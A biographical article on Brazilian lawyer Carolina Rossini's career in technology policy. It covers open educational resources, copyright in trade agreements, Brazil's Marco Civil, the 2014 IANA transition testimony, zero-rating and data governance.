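# Carolina Rossini: a Brazilian lawyer's career in technology policy

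## Legal training and early work on open education and intellectual property

Carolina Rossini is a Brazilian-born lawyer who works on technology policy, the laws and public decisions that shape how people use the internet, digital works and data. In more than 25 years she has been a company lawyer, a law teacher, an advocate and a founder of research institutes, first in Brazil and later in the United States. She spent much of the first half of her career on intellectual property, the exclusive rights the law gives authors and inventors.

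The table lists her main posts, with dates mostly from biographies that her employers published. Where a biography gives only the order of her jobs, the table gives the closest date on record.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Six or seven years, to the mid-2000s | In-house lawyer, Telefónica group, Brazil and Spain |
| 2004–2006 | Law teacher and director of the law clinic, Fundação Getulio Vargas, Rio de Janeiro |
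| From 2008 | Founder, Brazilian open educational resources project |
| Three years, including 2010 | Fellow and project coordinator, Berkman Center, Harvard University |
| In post by July 2012 | International intellectual property director, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Until early 2014 | Project director, Open Technology Institute, New America |
| From February 2014 | Head of international policy, Public Knowledge |
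| Before Access Now | Policy manager for connectivity, Facebook |
| To 2019 | Director of the RightsCon conference in Tunis, Access Now |
| 2019–2021 | Co-founder and chief executive, Portulans Institute |
| Before her present post | Co-founder and director, Datasphere Initiative |
| Present post | Director of public interest technology programs and professor of practice, University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst |

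### Studies and first jobs

Rossini earned her law degree at the University of São Paulo in 2000. Several of her English biographies, including Boston University School of Law's *Carolina Rossini*, call it a JD, which in the United States is a professional degree for people who already hold a first degree in another subject. Brazilians study law straight after secondary school, so hers is a first degree, and an older profile, the Berkman Center's *Participant/carolina-rossini*, lists it as "Bachelor in Law". She earned an MBA at Instituto de Empresa in Spain in 2004, on a scholarship from Telefónica, according to her current faculty page, UMass' *Carolina Rossini*. She then took a master's in international economic relations at Santiago Dantas, a graduate programme of the universities UNICAMP and UNESP. UMass and Boston University School of Law date that degree to 2005, while the Berkman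 Center and Portulans Institute's *Carolina Rossini* give 2006. She completed an LLM, a postgraduate degree for trained lawyers, in intellectual property at Boston University in 2008.

Rossini's first job after law school was at Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications group. She worked for its internet provider, Terra, as what Cyber Dialogue, in a 2014 biography, called a transactions attorney, a lawyer who drafts and negotiates a company's contracts. Sources differ on how long she stayed. The Berkman Center says almost seven years, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in its announcement introducing her to members, says the first six years after law school. Six years from 2000 would run to 2006, two years after she began teaching, so she may have done both jobs at once for a while.

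Rossini taught at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research foundation. According to UMass, she founded FGV's law clinic in Rio de Janeiro, a course in which students handle real legal problems under supervision, and directed it from 2004 to 2006. She lectured on intellectual property and joined the Brazilian team of Creative Commons, which writes free standard licences for authors who want to share their work. She also assisted with research on access to medicines and on genetic resources, and she represented academics in the Brazilian delegation when parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Curitiba.

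In 2006 Rossini, Carlos Affonso and Danilo Doneda wrote a study of spam and privacy for the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups all have seats on the committee. Specialists call this approach, in which governments don't make the rules alone, multistakeholder governance. It draws on the people who run and use networks, who know things that ministries do not. Critics usually object that most of the participants answer to no electorate, and that well-funded ones can afford to attend more meetings.

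### The Brazilian project on open educational resources

Rossini moved to the United States around 2007. From there, in 2008, she founded a project on open educational resources (OER) in Brazil, the work her biographies most often credit her with. OER are teaching materials that anyone may use, copy and adapt, because they are openly licensed or in the public domain, where copyright no longer applies. The project had a grant from the Open Society Institute, a private foundation, and the backing of FGV's law school in São Paulo. It was to produce a study of Brazilian policy and a toolkit on licences, hold a conference, and build a community of people in Brazil who cared about OER and had contacts abroad. The conference took place in October 2009.

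*The State and Challenges of OER in Brazil* (Rossini, 2010), a green paper meant to open a policy discussion, began from a copyright law that made ordinary student habits illegal. The 1998 statute protects a work for 70 years after its author's death and contains no general exception for education. Article 46 lets a reader make one copy of "short extracts" for private use, provided that the reader does the copying and seeks no gain. Lawyers disputed every part of that rule, including how short an extract must be, whether a student who pays a copy shop counts as the copier, and whether a campus shop that charges only its costs seeks gain. In 2003 Congress changed the penal code so that copying a whole book once, for private use and without profit, was no longer a crime, but it remained a civil wrong for which the publisher could claim compensation.

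Students copied books anyway. The consumer group IDEC had calculated in 2008 that a first-year student at a public institution needed books worth about R$2,578 on average, more than five times the monthly minimum wage. That figure excluded almost a third of the titles, which were out of print. Some universities tried to help by ruling that 10 per cent of a book counted as a short extract. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, an American industry group, responded by pressing for Brazil's return to the "Special 301" list, which names countries whose intellectual property protection the US government considers inadequate. The universities withdrew their rules. Brazil's association of reprographic rights holders also sued copy shops and ran a campaign with the slogan "Copying Books is a Crime". Rossini complained that the campaign made no distinction for books that were out of print,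 openly licensed or in the public domain.

An open licence avoids this dispute. The author keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance, on stated terms, so a teacher can correct a chapter, translate it or use parts of it in a lesson without finding the owner and asking. The simplest Creative Commons licence requires only credit to the author. Other open licences add conditions, and nobody can lawfully combine materials in a new work if their conditions conflict, which is why Rossini wanted a single licensing policy for all publicly funded projects. Only the holder of the rights can grant an open licence, and professors who hand out copies of their own textbooks have most likely already signed the economic rights over to a publisher.

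She proposed making the licence a condition of funding. For university books, she relied on GPOPAI, a research group at the University of São Paulo, which had examined 1,910 books assigned in courses and found that full-time professors at public institutions had written 86 per cent of them. GPOPAI also estimated that public funds covered about 82 per cent of the cost of a book based on a master's thesis and 90 per cent for one based on a doctoral thesis. Those shares are high partly because they include the scholarships that funded the research as well as the cost of making the book. They still support her main point that taxpayers had paid for most of the work before a publisher sold it back to students.

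Brazil's federal government buys textbooks centrally and gives them to pupils free of charge. In 2007 it ordered 110 million books for elementary schools at a cost of about R$560 million, or roughly R$5 a copy. Books for private schools, which families buy individually, cost about five times as much. Four publishing groups received about 84 per cent of the government's money, based on purchase figures that Rossini reproduced. To sell to the programme, publishers must register under an official call, submit their books for expert evaluation and, after teachers have made their choices, negotiate a price with one federal agency. The government's control over these terms means it could also require open licences. Rossini recommended a federal law requiring them for all educational resources that federal, state or local governments develop or pay for.

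This part of her argument is weaker than the part about professors. The state paid R$5 for a copy of a schoolbook and got none of the rights in it, and publishers could accept so low a price while they sold similar titles to private schools for much more. An open licence would threaten those sales, so publishers would presumably have wanted a higher price from the state. Whether the public gained overall would depend on the size of the increase and on how many teachers adapted the books. Rossini saw obstacles among both publishers, who regarded open and digital materials as a challenge to their business, and teachers, who were attached to the printed textbook as an organised course with a method behind it.

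She also examined 11 Brazilian projects that offered educational material more openly, among them the Open University of Brazil, a network of public universities for distance learning. Several were considered "open" but did not meet international definitions, because they had no clear policy on what users could do with the material. Teachers could read it but could not tell whether they were allowed to change or share it. At the same time, schools in two states were using a toolkit from the American Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft and others that, by her account, treated the reuse of content as piracy and left out open licensing.

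Her other recommendations were clearer copyright exceptions for education, disclosure of wholesale textbook prices, training for teachers, credit toward promotion for people who contribute new OER, and common technical standards for online collections. She looked to a copyright bill for the exceptions, which the Ministry of Culture was then taking through regional and national forums with many kinds of participants. This was a looser form of multistakeholder governance than the Internet Steering Committee, since the ministry ran the forums and Congress would decide on the bill. The green paper was a working draft, and some of its numbers need care. The summary gives the education ministry's budget as more than R$41 billion, while the main text gives it as more than R$4 billion.

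It is hard to establish how much of this became law because of the project. The project used the recommendations in talks with the Ministry of Education and city governments. Cyber Dialogue wrote in 2014 of "concrete legislative and policy change results already in place", and Access Now's *Carolina Rossini (Archived Bio)* credits the project with changing law and regulations at both federal and state level. Neither biography names a law, a decree or a bill. Balbino and Barbosa, in *Open Educational Practices Mediated by Technology in Initial Teacher Education*, date Brazil's first legislation specifically on OER to 2011, one year after the green paper, and report that public policy has advanced since. The timing fits the biographies' claims, but the Cape Town Open Education Declaration, an international statement of 2007, had already urged governments to open up taxpayer-funded educational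 materials, and Brazilian officials could have taken the idea from there.

The project's publications include *Recursos Educacionais Abertos* (2012), which Rossini edited with Bianca Santana and Nelson Pretto. The editors followed their own advice by choosing a licence that lets anyone copy and remix all or part of the book if they cite the source. Instituto EducaDigital, a Brazilian non-profit, later took over leading the project. Officials still needed practical help some years later, and Sebriam, Markun and Gonsales (2017) wrote them a guide to adopting an OER policy, *Como implementar uma política de Educação Aberta e Recursos Educacionais Abertos (REA)*.

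### Harvard and open access

For much of this time Rossini was at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, where she was a fellow for three years. She coordinated the Industrial Cooperation Project, did research for it, and worked with Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar whose book *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) is about people producing information together over the internet, often outside firms and markets. The Berkman Center does not credit her with any particular finding from the project. In 2009 she wrote a paper with Silas Bauer on intellectual property in the alternative energy market and another with Erhardt Graeff on American public policy on OER.

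Rossini had been interested in open access, the free online availability of peer-reviewed research articles, since before she went to Harvard. In October 2007 she told an open access mailing list that she had just finished a paper called "The Open Access Movement: opportunities and challenges for developing countries" (Rossini, 2007). She had written it for the internet governance programme of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats. In 2008, conferences in France and Ghana accepted the paper and a Brazilian law journal published it.

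Three years later, Rossini (2010) made her case on the same subject in *Access to Knowledge as a Foundation for an Open World*, an essay for a magazine on university technology. She argued that print made free access impossible because readers without a well-stocked library could not reach the knowledge at all, whereas online an extra reader costs almost nothing. Developing countries benefit because their scientists can follow research that their libraries could not afford, and because researchers who can publish to a worldwide audience from home have less reason to emigrate. If the articles also carry open licences, people can translate them into local languages or search thousands of them by computer. Her example was a journal on neglected tropical diseases that drew 40 per cent of its peer reviewers from developing countries. She conceded that most open material was in English, which makes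 it less useful to people who do not read the language.

Some 97 per cent of Brazilian journals are open access, according to GOAP, a survey of open access around the world. The benefit to authors is much less certain. Researchers build careers on publishing in journals that their colleagues abroad read and that evaluators recognise, and making a journal free does not bring it those readers or that recognition. Contreras (2012), in *Open Access Scientific Publishing and the Developing World*, called for better indexes of good journals from poorer countries and for universities to reward publication in them. He also wanted financial models that would make institutions there less dependent on what he called information philanthropy. Leslie Chan, who signed the open access movement's founding declaration in Budapest, told Hillyer and Okune in *Confessions of an Open Access Advocate* that he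 worried the large publishers had taken over the movement and that it might have worked against local development.

### Copyright in trade agreements

Brazil's universities had dropped their 10 per cent rule under pressure from an American trade process. Rossini went on to work on trade at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. On her appointment, she told EFF that "IP-maximalist trade agreements" threatened the basic rights of internet users. She was its international intellectual property director by 2 July 2012, when she addressed trade negotiators under that title. She had left EFF before February 2014, when she joined Public Knowledge after a period at New America.

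She had most in mind the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an agreement then under negotiation between the United States and other Pacific countries. Governments kept the draft secret, so outside groups had to argue from leaks and in short slots at "stakeholder" events. This gave them a much smaller role than the shared rule-making of the Brazilian committee. At the San Diego round, Rossini's *TPMs and Access Rights* (2012) challenged the rules for technological protection measures (TPMs), or digital locks, which are software that stops people from copying or opening a film, song or e-book.

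The WIPO Copyright Treaty already required its members to give digital locks "adequate legal protection", but let them decide how. The American proposal for the TPP was far more specific and would have banned breaking a lock and making or distributing tools to do so, with criminal penalties and eight narrow exceptions. Breaking a lock would have been a separate offence, even if no copyright infringement followed. Copyright gives an author control over only certain acts, such as copying. Rossini pointed out that if the law forbids opening the lock for any reason, the owner gains control over all access, including access that copyright law permits. A blind reader may have a legal right to turn an e-book into speech but no legal way to do it. A teacher who takes a short clip from a DVD for a class is in the same position.

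As evidence, she pointed to the United States, which had adopted such rules in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A music industry group had threatened to sue the Princeton professor Edward Felten and his team over a paper on security flaws. In 2005, a researcher who had found a dangerous program on Sony BMG's music CDs spent weeks consulting lawyers before warning the public. Makers of printer cartridges and garage door openers had gone to court under the same law to keep out competitors. These are real harms, but an advocacy group's list of incidents doesn't show how common they were or how much piracy the law prevented.

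Supporters of strict rules on digital locks argue that one person who breaks the lock on a film can supply copies to everybody else, so a law against only the later copying comes too late. Tools are harder to regulate because a program that helps a blind reader can also help a pirate. Rossini proposed punishing only those who knowingly break a lock in order to infringe copyright, and letting governments grant exemptions for tools as well as for acts. Her first proposal would have protected teachers and blind readers, but it would have required prosecutors to prove a purpose. Under the second, a lawful tool could still be misused. She would have preferred the TPP to contain no detailed rules on locks and let each country find its own balance.

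During the same round the US Trade Representative announced a proposal on copyright exceptions. It drew on the "three-step test" in world trade law. As reproduced in Scoop's *Civil Society Groups on U.S. TPP Copyright Proposal* (2012), the test requires countries to confine exceptions to "certain special cases" that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation. American officials presented the proposal as a concession to users. The advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) quoted them as saying that no earlier US trade agreement had obliged countries to seek "an appropriate balance" in their copyright systems. Other supporters of the test argued that clear rights help trade, and that American fair use, which leaves judges to decide case by case, may not suit other legal systems. EFF, with Rossini as its press contact, joined three other groups in objecting that the test could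 restrict exceptions like fair use. After the text leaked in August, a wider coalition added, in a statement republished by infojustice, that the proposal extended the test to exceptions it did not then cover. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since the test could considerably restrict a country's exceptions even though a duty to seek balance would not.

Two months after San Diego, Rossini (2012) told negotiators in Virginia, in *Freedom of Expression, Indirect Censorship & Liability for Internet Intermediaries*, that the draft opened the way to cutting off users after repeated accusations, filtering all traffic and blocking websites. She argued that a single post is worth almost nothing to the company hosting it, and that paying an employee to judge its legality costs more than the company will ever earn from it, so a company facing possible liability takes the post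 down. American law already let copyright owners demand removal without going to a judge, and a user who objected could wait 10 to 14 days to get the material back, a long delay for an election video. She wanted intermediaries to pass complaints on to users and leave the decision to the courts. This would put copyright owners at a disadvantage, since a lawsuit over each file takes far longer than copying one, and the American procedure was already a compromise between the copyright and telecommunications industries.

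The United States withdrew from the TPP in 2017. When the remaining eleven countries signed their own version the following year, they suspended its articles on digital locks and on the liability of internet providers.

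## Internet governance and access: the Marco Civil, the 2014 testimony and Facebook

### The Marco Civil

When Rossini told trade negotiators in 2012 that courts should decide which posts come down, Brazil's Congress was already considering a bill that took the same approach. The bill became the Marco Civil, which sets out rights and duties on the internet and is often called Brazil's internet bill of rights. The Ministry of Justice had begun drafting it in 2009 through online public consultations. President Dilma Rousseff signed it into law on 23 April 2014 in São Paulo, at NETmundial, an international meeting on internet governance.

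Wikipedia's *Brazilian Civil Rights Framework for the Internet* credits Rossini with translating the approved law into English. This is weak evidence because anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other translations exist, including one by Fernanda Belotti Alice that the Chamber of Deputies published in 2016. Her work as a commentator is better documented. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, reported on a 2014 panel about internet legislation where she responded to the speakers on behalf of the Open Technology Institute (OTI), part of the Washington think tank New America. The speakers included Danilo Doneda of the Ministry of Justice, her co-author on the 2006 spam study, and Laura Tresca of the free expression group Artigo 19, who said the new law guaranteed freedom of expression, network neutrality and privacy.

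Network neutrality is the principle that operators carry all traffic on equal terms. Presidência da República's *Lei Nº 12.965* (2014) requires them to treat data packets alike whatever their content, origin, destination, service, device or application. An operator therefore cannot slow down a video service that competes with its own. It may treat traffic differently only when technically essential to the service, or to give emergency services priority. The president must regulate these exceptions after consulting the Steering Committee and the telecommunications agency.

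The law protects privacy in some ways and weakens it in others. Companies need a user's express consent to collect personal data, and only a court can order them to disclose private messages. Foreign companies that serve Brazilians must comply too, and a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil. But companies must also keep records on all their users. Connection providers must store the times each customer was online and the internet address used for a year. Commercial websites and apps must store the times people used them and the addresses they came from for six months. Investigators can often match the two sets of records to find the person behind an anonymous post. They need a court order for these records, but authorities with the legal power to ask can get a subscriber's personal details and home address without one.

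Under Article 19, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Artigo 19 (2017), named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than this one, argued that companies left to judge content themselves would go too far and might even censor. For nude or sexual images shared without consent, a notice from the victim is enough, without a court order. Copyright stayed under the older law until Congress passed a special one, so the rule did not apply to copyright, the field in which Rossini had argued for it.

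In 2015 Rossini, Doneda and Francisco Brito Cruz assessed the law for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, an international panel. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025) cites their paper as *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Brazilian Internet Bill of Rights*. The text of the law supports the mixed verdict in that title. Its requirement for court orders protects users, because a judge must rule on a complainant's demands over someone else's posts or messages. But its compulsory record-keeping covers millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and the stored records can be stolen. The law helped Brazil's reputation abroad, and Index on Censorship wrote in *Brazil* (2014) that the country could become an influential world leader on internet rights.

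Pressure to make platforms do more grew after 8 January 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília. Many people blamed social media for the attack, according to *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?*. By April 2025, *Article 19 of the Marco Civil* (Wentworth and Wagner, 2025) was calling platform regulation one of Brazil's most pressing issues. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights. A platform can now owe damages if it leaves up criminal or otherwise unlawful content after a private notice. Liability still requires a court order in cases of defamation, and for email and private messaging services. The court presumed platforms liable for paid advertisements and content spread by bot networks. It also told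 them to remove the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism, without waiting for a complaint. These rules apply until Congress passes new ones.

Any 2015 assessment of the law, including Rossini's, therefore describes a liability rule that now applies much more narrowly, though the rules on neutrality and records remain in force. The change helps people who would otherwise have had to sue while a post about them spread. It also brings back the risk to lawful posts that Rossini had described to the trade negotiators.

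### The 2014 testimony on the IANA functions

Rossini testified to a US House subcommittee on 2 April 2014, three weeks before Rousseff signed the Marco Civil. The hearing was about the IANA functions, the central record-keeping for internet names and numbers. When a browser looks up the numerical address for a site's name, the search starts from the root, a list of every ending, such as .com or .br, and the servers responsible for it. ICANN, a non-profit in California, managed that list, allocated blocks of addresses and recorded the technical codes that networks share. It did this under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. ICANN's multistakeholder groups developed policy, and NTIA checked that changes to the root were accurate and had followed procedure.

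In March NTIA had announced that it intended to hand over this oversight if ICANN could organise an acceptable plan. The plan had to support multistakeholder governance, keep the name system secure and stable, meet the needs of IANA's customers and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or intergovernmental body. Rossini spoke in favour of the transfer on behalf of both OTI and her new employer, the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, though the subcommittee listed her only under OTI.

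In *Testimony of Carolina Rossini*, Rossini (2014) argued that the United States would be keeping a promise. In 1998 the Commerce Department had committed to letting the private sector lead, and it had meant to complete the handover by 2000. Both houses of Congress had unanimously endorsed multistakeholder governance in 2012. She added that the internet is a patchwork of networks whose common rules already come from multistakeholder work, and that its governance should reflect this. The history was less consistent than she suggested. In *Ensuring the Security, Stability, Resilience, and Freedom of the Global Internet*, DelBianco (2014) recalled that the House had also voted unanimously in 2005 for the Commerce Department to keep its oversight of ICANN. That same year, the Bush administration said it would keep authorising changes to the root.

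She then turned to human rights, arguing that freedom of speech and assembly online depend on the network's design and that whoever controls the network can change them. Its creators chose an open system, partly because open systems are easier to run on slow computers and weak connections, and that openness lets people publish and organise without asking permission. She said transparent, democratic oversight would make it far harder for a ruler to "turn off the internet". It is difficult to see how, since a government that blocks Twitter, as Turkey was doing that spring, gives the order to operators on its own territory and needs nothing from ICANN. Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, made the same point to the subcommittee about Russia and China, according to the hearing transcript, *Ensuring the Security, Stability, Resilience, and Freedom of the Global Internet* (House Committee on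 Energy and Commerce, 2015).

Most of Rossini's case rested on what would happen if the United States refused the transfer. Other governments resented that one of them supervised a global resource. At a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, some had tried to extend a treaty to cover decisions about the internet. In October 2013 the main technical organisations, including ICANN, had called for a system that put all governments and other participants on an equal footing. Rossini thought American control was largely symbolic but gave authoritarian states an argument for moving the functions to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which they had more influence. "A change is going to come," she wrote, predicting that without the transfer a UN agency would get the functions in the near term. She did not explain how the UN could take them while the United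 States held the contract. DelBianco told the subcommittee that any such attempt was a "nonstarter" as long as the United States held it.

DelBianco ran NetChoice, an association of online businesses, and agreed with Rossini that the United States could not keep its role forever. He was more concerned with what would hold ICANN to its duties afterwards. In 2009 ICANN had signed the Affirmation of Commitments, which subjected it to periodic reviews but which it could cancel with 120 days' notice. He thought the fear of losing the IANA contract kept ICANN from cancelling. He wanted to test any new arrangement against eight scenarios. In one, the committee of governments that advises ICANN switches from consensus to majority voting. Only 61 governments had attended its latest meeting, so 31 would have been a majority, and they might advise ICANN to suspend a domain ending such as .corrupt for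 carrying criticism of officials. In another, Russia annexes the rest of Ukraine and asks ICANN to redirect .ua to a Russian server. Rossini relied on NTIA's conditions for accepting a plan, but those conditions did not settle how well the plan would work years later.

Republicans on the subcommittee wanted more time. John Shimkus and Marsha Blackburn had introduced the DOTCOM Act, which could have delayed the transfer for up to a year while the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, studied the proposals. Greg Walden, the chairman, argued that nobody could undo the transfer once it began. Lee Terry asked who would correct ICANN's mistakes after NTIA left. Shimkus said he only wanted to verify what the administration had promised. Rossini objected that a delay would strengthen the governments the bill's sponsors feared, because they could point to it as proof that Washington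 would never give up control.

The members questioned her on this. Robert Latta asked whether the danger from the UN was a reason to get the safeguards right, and she agreed but said that timing mattered. When Mike Doyle, a Democrat, asked what a year's delay would do, she said it would let undemocratic governments speak more loudly at NETmundial later that month and at an ITU conference in November. Shimkus asked her to show where his bill sought to block the transfer "in the name of human rights". She replied that she did not understand her testimony that way and that her concern was the delay, although the phrase does appear in her written summary. As a compromise, she suggested that the process continue, with a GAO report as one contribution among many. DelBianco similarly wanted GAO to start at once on defining terms and risks, so that the people drafting the plans could use its work.

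The House passed a revised DOTCOM Act in June 2015, but the Senate did not. GAO published its report that August, and NTIA extended ICANN's contract by a year. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and US oversight ended on 1 October 2016. An affiliate of ICANN now performs the IANA functions. Under ICANN's new bylaws, its community can reject budgets and remove directors, and governments' advice carries special weight only if no government formally objects, which addresses DelBianco's voting scenario. The transfer came a year after the original target of September 2015, and the ITU did not take over in the meantime. That counts against Rossini's warning about delay, but only partly, because the US government had by then publicly committed to ending its oversight.

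### Zero-rating and Facebook

By July 2015 Rossini was vice president for international policy at Public Knowledge. That month she and Taylor Moore, a Google policy fellow there, published a working paper, *Exploring Zero-Rating Challenges: Views from Five Countries*. Zero-rating is a mobile operator's practice of not counting certain apps or sites against a customer's data allowance. Stella (2015) announced the paper on 28 July in *Public Knowledge Publishes Net Neutrality Paper Investigating Zero-Rating Practices*. The paper uses case studies to compare how the five countries responded to zero-rating. It also explains letters that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, exchanged in 2014 with the telecommunications regulator of Chile, where a 2010 law protects network neutrality.

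In a statement that Public Knowledge issued with the paper, Rossini said that countries had changed clear laws to accommodate some zero-rating. She noted that operators' goals ranged from marketing to providing information about public services and connecting more people. She urged policymakers to get past "the rhetoric of good intentions" and look at the facts. In the statement, she supported strong neutrality rules but did not call for a ban on all zero-rating.

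The Marco Civil does not settle whether operators may zero-rate apps. It requires them to treat packets equally, but an operator can carry a zero-rated app at the same speed as other traffic and change only the price. The law also protects freedom of business models if they do not conflict with its other principles. *Beyond 'zero sum'* (Hoskins, 2019) examines several forms of zero-rating that operators were offering in four countries, including Brazil.

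Rossini later worked at Facebook as a policy manager for connectivity. Her biographies list the job between Public Knowledge and Access Now, so it began after July 2015 and ended before she ran Access Now's 2019 conference. Facebook's connectivity projects at the time included Wi-Fi hotspots, undersea cables and drones, so her title alone does not show how involved she was in Free Basics, its best-known zero-rated service.

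Free Basics was a package of simple websites, including a version of Facebook, that customers of partner operators could open without paying for data. Facebook called it Internet.org until 2015. Sites had to meet Facebook's technical rules, which excluded data-heavy uses such as video. Their traffic passed through Facebook's servers so that operators could recognise it and not charge for it.

Facebook presented the service as a first step online for people who could not afford data or saw no reason to buy it. It said that half of the people who came online this way were paying for full access within 30 days, but this figure does not show how many would have paid anyway. According to CDT (2016), an American digital rights group, supporters of zero-rating in general see it as efficient price discrimination because cheaper access brings in people who would otherwise stay offline, which also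 benefits operators and websites. Cullen International's *Role of zero rating offers* (2022), commissioned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, found that such offers played a significant role in keeping people connected during the pandemic.

Critics replied that Facebook had made itself a gatekeeper. Someone with no money for data could read what was in the package but could not check it against anything outside, and a local competitor that stayed out had to attract users who would pay for data, while Facebook's package was free. CIMA, an American organisation that supports independent media, noted that Chile and India had both rejected zero-rating arrangements on net neutrality grounds. In India the dispute centred on Free Basics, and Kak's *Lessons from global practices on "zero-rating"* recounted that the regulator eventually banned all forms of zero-rating. The OECD's *The effects of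 zero rating* more cautiously concluded that consumers can gain or lose, and that regulators should consider how much competition exists among both internet providers and content companies. By that test, Free Basics would do most harm where Facebook already dominated social media and customers had few operators to choose from.

Rossini's 2015 position was close to the OECD's, since she too wanted regulators to examine actual practices. With that position, she could have supported Free Basics in one country and opposed it in another. Her biographies include no opinion on the service from her time at Facebook, and joining the company does not show that she changed her mind.

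### RightsCon in Tunis

Rossini left Facebook for Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, where she directed its annual conference, RightsCon. The 2019 meeting took place in Tunis from 11 to 14 June, the first time Access Now had held it in the Middle East and North Africa. Activists, companies, officials and engineers attend RightsCon to discuss human rights online, but they adopt no binding rules. The Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, works in a similar way, and Rossini had recommended it to Congress in 2014 as a model of open discussion. Tunisia had become a democracy after its 2011 revolution, so activists could presumably speak more freely there than in most neighbouring countries.

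## Data and AI governance: the Datasphere Initiative and UMass Amherst

### Portulans Institute and digital trade

In 2019, Rossini co-founded Portulans Institute, a think tank in Washington. It publishes the Network Readiness Index, which ranks countries by how well they can use digital technology. The World Economic Forum produced the index until 2016. The index scores each country on technology, people, governance and impact, then combines the scores, so a country with fast networks and weak privacy law may rank beside one with slow networks and strong privacy law. Rossini was the institute's chief executive for its first two years and later its senior adviser, according to the World Economic Forum.

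She also wrote an essay on the World Trade Organization's role in the digital economy, which is close to her earlier work on the Trans-Pacific Partnership. UMass still lists trade agreements among the forms of governance she studies, along with soft law, meaning standards and guidelines that no court enforces. Trade rules can stop a government from requiring companies to store data inside the country. Exporters of digital services generally want such rules because separate servers in every market are expensive. Governments that resist them want to avoid committing themselves while they decide how to regulate foreign companies.

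### The Datasphere Initiative

Rossini's next organisation, the Datasphere Initiative, tried to get away from this argument between free flow and national control. It is a non-profit that works on the governance of data across borders. Its other founders include Bertrand de La Chapelle and Lorrayne Porciuncula, the executive director. It began inside the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which deals with how national laws apply to a global internet. Porciuncula headed the network's data programme from 2020 to 2021, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Lorrayne Porciuncula*.

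The Datasphere Initiative defines the datasphere as the system that contains all types of data "and their dynamic interactions with human groups and norms". It therefore includes datasets, the people who produce them, use them or are affected by them, and the laws and customs that apply. In slides explaining the idea, the organisation complained that governments deal with privacy, trade, security and competition separately, and that the resulting patchwork creates more problems than it solves.

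Suppose that hospitals in several countries want to study a rare disease using one another's patient records. A lawyer who treats data as property would ask who owns the records, which has no good answer because a record concerns the patient, the hospital created it, and a copy sent abroad leaves the original where it was. A privacy lawyer would ask whether the patients agreed or whether the law allows the use on other grounds. This protects the patients, but it does not settle whether a hospital in a poor country that contributes records will be able to afford the resulting treatment. Unlike these older approaches, thinking in terms of the datasphere would mean considering all these questions together, along with the interests of future patients.

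The Initiative also wanted policymakers to focus less on where data sits and more on who may use it and for what. Some technical methods make this practical. With federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model, not the records. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data it cannot read. The slides suggested using such methods to share carbon emissions data along supply chains, where a manufacturer needs figures from suppliers who may not want to reveal their business.

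The most ambitious proposal was a framework convention for the datasphere. Under such a treaty, states first agree on general principles and negotiate detailed duties later, as they did on climate change after 1992. The Initiative cited a 2021 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which called existing international institutions "not fit for purpose" for governing data. Even if governments accept that, they would still have to agree on a replacement, and those that disagree about surveillance or the power of foreign technology companies would bring the same disagreements to a new treaty.

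The breadth of the idea also carries a risk. A privacy right is a claim that holds even when ignoring it would be useful to others. If officials weigh that claim against economic growth and scientific progress as parts of one system, it may lose more often. The Initiative's answer was a "Goldilocks zone" between too many restrictions and too few protections. The term describes the aim well enough, but people who disagree about how much protection is enough can all claim to be in the zone.

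The Datasphere Governance Atlas, one of the organisation's early projects, mapped more than 200 organisations working on data governance and recorded their objectives. Such a map can help a ministry find partners or notice that two groups are doing the same work. It is less useful for judging influence, because a single regulator with the power to fine companies may matter more than dozens of research groups.

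Rossini was the Initiative's director of policy and research. The organisation published the slides, the atlas and the later work on sandboxes under its own name, so they are evidence of what she helped to build but only weak evidence of her own opinions. Datasphere Initiative's *Our team* now lists her as senior adviser and co-founder. She had changed roles by the time the page listed the 2025–2026 fellows, but her World Economic Forum biography, copyrighted 2024, still gives the older post.

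### Regulatory sandboxes

The Datasphere Initiative put much of its effort into sandboxes. It distinguished operational sandboxes, where people can work with real data in a protected environment, from regulatory sandboxes, where officials and companies try out a new technology under agreed conditions (Datasphere Initiative, 2022). A project can combine both. The Initiative's report *Sandboxes for data* came out on 25 May 2022 with support from the British government's digital department. More than 80 professionals from 33 countries attended the online launch, according to the Initiative's *What are sandboxes and how could they address cross-border data challenges?*.

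The report took its precedent from financial technology. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016 for companies whose products did not fit the existing rules. A company applied with a test plan, and the regulator limited how many customers could take part and for how long. The regulator could grant a restricted licence, waive some of its own rules or explain how it would interpret them. The company had to protect customers during the test and report the results, and could then apply for a full licence. The regulator learned how the product worked before deciding how to regulate such products generally.

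Data protection authorities later adopted the method. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, began its own sandbox in 2019. Jisc, a non-profit that provides technology to universities, joined to write a code of practice on using records of student activity to improve student support. A fall in library visits or log-ins might mean that a student is in trouble or only that the student studies at home, and many students would object to the monitoring. The law allowed some uses of these records but didn't specify them in detail, so Jisc and the regulator both had a reason to work through the cases together.

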